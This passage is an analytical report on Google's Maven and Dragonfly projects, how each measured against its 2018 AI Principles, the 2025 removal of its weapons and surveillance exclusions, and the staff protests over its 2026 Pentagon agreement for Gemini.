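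Neither man named a product, a paper or a transfer of technology in that exchange. ITPro's *Top US general accuses Google of working to ‘directly benefit’ Chinese military* said it was unclear what benefit Dunford meant, and suggested that he might have meant the Beijing AI centre. The two men instead described how technology moves in China. Shanahan said that state-owned enterprises made up $5 trillion of the Chinese economy and formed "a direct pipeline" from civilian to military use, and that theft added to this. A week later, at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Dunford said that a company doing business in China typically had to accept a Communist Party cell, through which its intellectual property would reach the military. He called separating the Party, the government and the military "a distinction without a difference", according to Defense One's *‘This is Not About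 Me and Google,’ Says Dunford* (2019).

Even if Dunford was right about the mechanism, the benefit he described was indirect, and the mechanism applied to far more companies than Google. IEEE Spectrum's *Pentagon Warns Silicon Valley About Aiding Chinese Military* noted that Amazon, Apple, IBM and Microsoft also had research centres in China. Dunford seemed to accept this when he said the matter was "not about me and Google". But if the problem was doing AI research in China, Google's decision on Maven was irrelevant, and a company that willingly worked for the Pentagon would have posed the same risk.

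Google answered, "We are not working with the Chinese military," and added that it was working with the Pentagon on cybersecurity, recruiting and health care. The denial and Dunford's accusation could both be true, because he had argued that Google could help the Chinese military without working with it. Elsa Kania, a researcher at CNAS who studied Chinese military technology, told IEEE Spectrum that she knew of no definitive public evidence that Google's activities had directly benefited that technology. But she thought there was "a real risk" through technology transfer and training talent, and noted that some of Google's current and potential partners, including Tsinghua and Fudan universities, were committed to the fusion strategy.

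President Trump changed his mind about the matter several times. On 16 March he tweeted that Google was "helping China and their military, but not the U.S." On 27 March, after meeting Pichai, he reported that Pichai was "totally committed to the U.S. Military". The Associated Press carried that phrase alongside a blander statement from Google that it was committed to working with the government. Hawley was not satisfied. The next day, in *Letter to Sundar Pichai, Chief Executive Officer of Google* (2019), he asked Pichai to explain himself to the public as well, and repeated a complaint from 1,400 Google employees that they lacked the information to make ethical decisions about their work. Human Rights Watch had reported that those employees also demanded an ethical assessment of Maven, but Hawley did not mention this.

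The dispute resumed in July, when Peter Thiel, an investor who backed Trump and sat on Facebook's board, accused Google of a "seemingly treasonous" decision to work with the Chinese military and not the American one. Hong Kong Free Press (2019) called the claim unsubstantiated, and Google called it baseless. The Los Angeles Times (2019) noted that Thiel had also faced criticism for stoking tensions with China to benefit his own business. Trump nevertheless promised on 16 July that his administration would "take a look".

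The administration's review was quick. On 24 July Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin said that he and the president "did diligence on this issue" and knew of no work with the Chinese government that raised concerns. He described Google's work in China as "very minimal" and limited to open-source projects, according to Hendel (2019), in *US Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin seemingly defuses Donald Trump’s ‘treason’ probe threat*. The only step he described was a meeting with Pichai that week. His statement mainly suggests that the administration had no evidence it wished to act on. It does little to address Dunford's concern about what happened to Google's research after it was done. An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2019) raised this objection the same day, arguing that the real danger was developing technology jointly with Chinese partners. Two days later Trump tweeted that there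 "may or may not be" national security concerns, according to SBS's *Trump takes on Google, Apple over China*.

In their 7 August letter to Pichai about the smart speaker, Hawley, Cotton and Rubio ignored Mnuchin's finding. They wrote that Google had accelerated work providing "a direct benefit to the Chinese military", presenting Dunford's disputed phrase as established fact. They added that it had done so "even as you refuse to work with the U.S. military", though Shanahan had declined to use the word "refuse". They also accused Google Translate of following the Party line because it had changed "sad" to "happy" when translating a sentence about seeing Hong Kong become part of China, but they gave no evidence that this was deliberate.

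Cotton and Rubio also changed their account of Google.cn. In August 2018, they and four colleagues recalled the praise Google won for ending its censorship. A year later, according to the text from Senator Josh Hawley's office, they told Pichai, "You were happy to censor", and said that Google had stopped only because hackers attacked it.

### Were Google's staff and managers consistent?

A person could take any of four positions on the two projects, and each has a principle behind it.

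| Maven | Dragonfly | A principle that supports this | Who came closest to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against | Against | Do not build tools that help the powerful oppress the vulnerable | Signers of the November letter |
| For | For | Serve people and governments everywhere within the law, and do good by taking part | Google's managers until June 2018 |
| For | Against | Help a democracy defend itself, but do not help an authoritarian state control its people | Cotton |
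| Against | For | Stay out of war, but offer civilian services even where the state restricts them | Google's managers after June 2018 |

The November letter's principle justifies opposing both projects only with an assumption the letter did not spell out. Dragonfly fits the principle easily, since the state would be using the software on its own citizens. Maven fits only if drone surveillance oppresses people, and the June letter argued that better targeting would spare civilians. Employees who thought Google should stay out of war had a different reason for opposing Maven. One employee grouped the two projects together, telling BuzzFeed News, "First it was the military industrial complex, now it's China."

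Google's employees disagreed about Dragonfly, so the workforce as a whole had no single position that could be inconsistent. 9to5Google's *Some Googlers support Dragonfly in opposing letter calling to continue project* quotes an internal letter, "Dragonfly is Google's Mission, Too", which about 500 employees signed. They argued that Google's absence from the country with the most internet users contradicted its mission, and that only further work could show whether an acceptable version was possible. They conceded that a careless version could do "more harm than good". The quoted passages don't show what the signatories thought of Maven, so they shouldn't be counted as favouring China over the Pentagon.

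Google's managers did apply a double standard. Opposing Maven while supporting Dragonfly would be defensible if a search engine harmed nobody, but the Dragonfly prototypes linked searches to users' phone numbers, and China imprisons people for what they write online. The managers also never claimed to be pacifists, and they had hoped that Maven would grow.

Secrecy probably explains much of the difference in timing. Employees outside the project protested quickly once they learned of Dragonfly. *Google Employees Outraged Over Its Chinese Search Engine* (Meyer, 2018) reported as many as 1,400 signatures on a letter of complaint by 17 August, just over two weeks after the first story. This evidence suggests that Google's managers wanted both projects and retreated from each when the resistance became too strong. That explanation is less flattering to Google than principle, but it does not require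 any preference for Beijing.

Google retreated further from Maven than from Dragonfly. Greene had ruled out a successor to Maven, but Pichai would not rule out a censored product for China.

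## What Google's AI Principles said about both projects, and how they changed

Google's critics could also judge both projects by the company's own rules. In April 2018, while the Maven petition was gathering signatures, Diane Greene told staff that Google was drafting ethical principles for its technology (Fortune, 2018). Pichai published the AI Principles on 7 June and called them "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development".

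### The text of June 2018

Google set seven objectives: its AI should benefit society, avoid unfair bias, be safe, remain accountable to people, protect privacy, meet high scientific standards, and be available for uses that accord with these principles. It then listed four kinds of application for which it would not "design or deploy" AI:

1. technologies likely to cause "overall harm" (where there was a material risk of harm, Google would proceed only if it believed the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks");
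2. weapons, and anything else "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury";
3. surveillance technologies that breach "internationally accepted norms";
4. technologies whose purpose conflicts with "widely accepted principles" of international law and human rights.

Pichai's promise to keep working with governments and the military in other areas stood directly below this list.

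How much the principles rule out depends on their qualifiers. In *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, Kelleher (2018) complained on the day the principles were published that nobody could tell which weapons had injury as their "principal purpose", or whose norms counted as accepted. A later version of Google's *AI Principles* added that "this list may evolve".

### Did Maven comply?

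Google was still working on Maven when the rules appeared, so whether they allowed the project was a practical question. The second exclusion is the obvious test. On the reading that favours Google, the software finds vehicles and people in video, and its principal purpose is to sort that video. Any injury comes later, after an analyst has checked the image and a commander has decided to strike, so the software does not "directly" facilitate it.

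The opposing reading relies on the words "or implementation". An object detector may be harmless in general, but the Pentagon was reportedly using this one in its war against the Islamic State, and the June letter praised Maven for making American targeting more accurate. If that was the software's purpose, it is hard to call its contribution to a strike indirect. This argument is stronger when the software tracks a person from place to place than when it labels a truck.

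Under the seventh objective, Google had to consider how easily someone could adapt a technology to a harmful use, and whether Google was supplying general-purpose tools or building something custom. Maven's technology was easy to adapt to a harmful use. Google said it was providing interfaces to its freely available TensorFlow software, which counted in its favor on the second point.

The other exclusions add little. Armies routinely watch battlefields from the air, so it would be hard to show that Maven broke an accepted norm of surveillance. Whether the benefits outweighed the risks would have depended on whether better targeting spared civilians. Google could have approved Maven under its own wording, but only by relying heavily on the words "principal" and "directly".

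### Did Dragonfly comply?

It is less clear that the rules covered Dragonfly. They applied to AI, which Google's post described as "computer programming that learns and adapts". Software that drops blacklisted websites, returns nothing for blacklisted phrases, or stores searches under a phone number follows fixed instructions rather than learning. On this reading, the parts of Dragonfly that people objected to were not AI.

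The exclusions are probably better read as covering whole applications, and modern search engines use machine learning to rank pages and interpret queries. Google's first objective promised to use AI to make "high-quality and accurate information readily available", so the company could not easily argue that a censored search engine was not an AI application.

The same sentence also supports Google's case, because in it Google promised to respect "cultural, social, and legal norms in the countries where we operate", and Chinese law required the censorship. But Google presented the exclusions as an addition to the objectives, so respect for local law did not override the exclusions.

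The link between searches and phone numbers falls under the third exclusion. Google had not specified in its principles which norms it meant, but it had already accepted some as a member of the Global Network Initiative, a coalition of companies, academics and human rights groups. Members commit to principles on privacy and promise to protect users' freedom of expression when governments demand censorship inconsistent with "internationally recognized laws and standards" (The Intercept, 2018). Google could have replied that many ordinary services tie searches to an account, but a system that let a Chinese partner look up a person's searches by phone number is hard to reconcile with those commitments.

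The fourth exclusion depends on a technology's "purpose". Pichai's defence of Dragonfly implied that its purpose was to inform people and that censorship was a condition of entering China. His critics could answer that parts of the project did not have that purpose. Jack Poulson, who had resigned over Dragonfly, told senators that its code would show Chinese users only government-approved air quality data, according to The Intercept's *Former Google Scientist Tells Senate to Act* (2018).

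Google wrote the AI Principles in response to Maven. But if Dragonfly counts as AI, it fits the third and fourth exclusions more clearly than Maven fits the second.

### The staff letter and Poulson's letter

Some employees had reached that conclusion by mid-August 2018, before the press reported the link to phone numbers. Two of them wrote in an email to colleagues that many staff believed Dragonfly "violates our AI principles", according to BuzzFeed News. They were circulating a letter to management that about 1,400 people signed. Its organisers included people who had taken part in the Maven protest.

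The letter itself was more careful. In the text printed in Gizmodo's *Here’s the Letter 1,400 Google Workers Sent Leadership in Protest*, the signers left the ethics of Dragonfly to other discussions and addressed how Google made decisions. They wrote that the project had gone ahead in secret "even with the AI Principles in place", and that this showed "the Principles alone are not enough". The criticism was a little unfair, since Dragonfly was more than a year old when Google published the principles. But Ben Gomes was still telling the team to get ready for launch six weeks after they were published.

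The signers asked for four things:

- an ethics review structure that included rank-and-file employees;
- ombudspeople whom staff had helped to choose;
- enough transparency for people to make an ethical choice about what they worked on;
- published "ethical test cases", including assessments of Dragonfly, Maven and Airgap GCP, a version of Google's cloud isolated from other networks.

The organisers wanted a process as well as an end to Dragonfly. They wrote in their email that protesting against one project at a time was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole" and worked only if employees knew that a project existed. According to the text from Human Rights Watch, the fourteen human rights groups that wrote to Pichai on 28 August cited the staff letter as evidence that Google's checks were not meaningful or transparent enough.

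Poulson, whose last day at Google was 31 August, said of ethical red lines, "We already wrote some down, but now we seem to be ..." (The Intercept (2018)). He believed he was one of about five people to resign over the project. On 24 September, two days before Keith Enright appeared before the Senate Commerce Committee, Poulson wrote to its members that Dragonfly "directly contradicts" the fourth exclusion, according to MediaPost's *Former Google Scientist Asks Senators For Answers On China Censorship Search Project*. He described the exclusion as covering any technology with a forbidden purpose, and so did not address the best argument against his claim, which was that Google's text covered only AI.

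Poulson's letter also described a "catastrophic failure" of the internal privacy review. According to The Intercept's sources, reviewers had approved parts of the code after colleagues told them it involved no user data, but later concluded that the colleagues had deliberately misled them. Poulson asked the senators to press Enright for answers and to protect future whistle-blowers.

Google said publicly that month that it was "not close to launching" search in China. That did not address the charge, because Google had promised not to *design* or deploy such technologies, and by then it had a working prototype.

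### Who decided whether a project complied?

The June 2018 principles did not specify who would apply them. In December, Google described three levels of review. A "responsible innovation" team, which included ethicists, lawyers and human rights specialists, made the first assessment. Senior experts from across the company gave advice, and a council of senior executives handled the hardest cases. Google said it had completed more than 100 reviews and had held back a general-purpose facial recognition product as a result.

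A Google spokesperson confirmed to Business Insider that Dragonfly was not among the projects reviewed, but the company did not immediately explain why. It also did not name the executives on the council, so outsiders could not tell whether the people judging a project had also sponsored it.

On 26 March 2019, Google announced an advisory council of eight outside experts, including a philosopher, a former diplomat and the head of a drone company. It dissolved the council nine days later, saying that the group could not work as intended "in the current environment" (Walker (2019), in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*).

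A later summary, Google's *The AI Principles Review Process*, compares the reviews to case law because reviewers apply earlier decisions and a new decision can become a precedent. Any team could ask for advice, and executives decided cases that might affect several products. Neither this summary nor the December update mentions the employee representatives or ombudspeople that staff had requested. Relying on precedents also has an obvious weakness if the most controversial project of the year is never reviewed.

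### The revision of February 2025

On 4 February 2025 Google removed all four exclusions. Demis Hassabis, who runs the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, announced new principles in a Google post, *Responsible AI*, which did not mention the removal. When the news agency AFP asked about it, a spokesperson pointed to the post, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025).

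The current text of Google's *AI Principles* treats the four subjects very differently:

| Subject | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall harm | Where the risk is material, benefits must substantially outweigh it | Likely benefits must substantially outweigh foreseeable risks, for all AI |
| Weapons | Excluded if injury is the principal purpose or implementation | Not mentioned |
| Surveillance | Excluded if it violates internationally accepted norms | Not mentioned |
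| International law and human rights | Excluded if the purpose contravenes accepted principles | A standard for oversight and due diligence |

Hassabis and Manyika gave two main reasons. The first was that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology, and governments and standards bodies had since published common frameworks for it. The second was the global competition for leadership in AI. They wrote that "democracies should lead", and that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that "supports national security".

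The second reason is close to what Cotton told the technology companies in 2018. It can justify more work for the Pentagon, but it does not explain why Google needed to drop its ban on surveillance that violates international norms. A democracy committed to human rights should be able to accept that ban. The first reason is stronger, because a company that sells the same model to millions of customers cannot foresee everything they will do with it. Yet Google could have kept a list of uses it would refuse to support, even if it could not catch every violation.

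*Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), by the American privacy group EPIC, called the change a broken promise. On 19 February 2025, the Democratic senators Edward Markey, Jeff Merkley and Peter Welch, none of whom had signed the August 2018 letter, wrote to Pichai. They called the new language "vague" and asked why Google had dropped the limits, whether it was developing weapons, and whether it would consult workers before doing anything that conflicted with the 2018 principles (Office of Senator Markey (2025)). The three senators were worried that Google would do too much for the military, whereas lawmakers in June 2018 had criticised it for doing too little.

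### Gemini on classified networks

By early 2026 the Pentagon was insisting that AI companies let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic, a rival AI developer, wanted to keep restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In response, the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and ordered military contractors to stop using its products.

Warner, who had led the August letter, wrote to Google's parent company and five other firms on 25 March. He and five Democratic colleagues supported military use of American AI but objected to the Pentagon's terms. They asked whether the companies' contracts required human oversight of autonomous strikes, and under what circumstances they would accept unlawful uses of their products. They wrote that the "any lawful use" standard created "unacceptable reputational risk and legal uncertainty" for American firms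 (Office of Senator Warner, *Warner Leads Colleagues in Pressing for Answers on AI Companies’ Engagements*, 2026).

A month later, Google agreed to such terms for the use of its Gemini models on classified networks. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reported that on 1 May the Pentagon named Google as one of eight companies with such agreements.

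*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of the terms. The agreement states that Gemini "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts said this wording did not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, said Google would also have to remove technical safeguards that blocked a lawful use. He thought OpenAI's contract was more protective, but cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of it.

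The 2018 principles would not necessarily have ruled out the whole agreement, because injuring people is not the principal purpose of a general-purpose model. But they would have required Google to refuse particular uses, which the reported terms do not allow it to do. The standard for surveillance has also changed, from international norms in the 2018 principles to American law in the agreement. Legal experts say American law lets the government buy personal data from brokers and analyse it with AI.

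### The protests of 2026

In a letter dated 27 April, hundreds of Google's AI researchers asked Pichai to refuse classified work. They wrote that AI systems "can centralize power and that they do make mistakes" (Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026)). The letter had nearly 600 signatures when news of the likely deal leaked, and about 1,000 by early May.

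Resignations followed over several months. A Google director left in June, saying management had "lost its moral compass" (Collins (2026), in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*). Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, explained his departure in July. The researcher Andreas Kirsch and the engineer Sofia Liguori left in October. Liguori, who had worked on routing electricity more efficiently, used sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after she learned of the agreement (Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*).

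Management held its position and told staff in a memo that Google "proudly" worked with the American military. A spokesperson told the BBC that Google reviewed all its public-sector contracts through a consistent process, which included checking compliance with its AI Principles, and that staff could raise concerns safely (王 (2026), in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*). Hassabis insisted that the principles "haven't changed", but Turner disputed this in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*.

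Hassabis's claim is defensible only if the principle was always to weigh benefits against risks, and the bans were just applications of it. Even then, Google may be unable to fulfill the promise he and Manyika made in 2025 to keep evaluating "specific work" in this way. Kirsch told the BBC that Google seemed to have no power to veto the Pentagon's uses of its AI and little knowledge of them. If he is right, Google can weigh the agreement as a whole, but not the individual uses that would determine whether the agreement does more good than harm.

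### Why staff had less leverage than in 2018

More than 4,000 people signed the Maven petition, about four times as many as signed the 2026 letter. This comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the later letter came largely from AI researchers, who are harder to replace than most staff. Even so, Google let the Maven contract lapse but went ahead in 2026 despite the letter.

Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened tech workers and that Google had learned from 2018 and closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. A DeepMind researcher said many colleagues did not know about the agreement, because management had never clearly announced it.

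The consequences of refusing had probably changed more. In 2018 Google gave up a contract worth perhaps $10 million and hopes of later work, and received some angry letters from Congress. In 2026 it had watched the Pentagon try to cut a competitor off from every military contractor, while OpenAI, xAI and others accepted the terms. Employees also could no longer argue that Google would be breaking its written promise on weapons, because it had withdrawn that promise a year earlier.

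Some staff and investors have turned to more formal pressure. DeepMind workers in Britain voted in May to unionise over the military contracts, and in June the world's largest sovereign wealth fund backed a push for more oversight of how governments use Google's technology, as Fortune reported. Liguori had told the BBC that her contract barred her from criticising Google for life. By November her campaign had helped force a reversal on gagging former staff, according to Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*.
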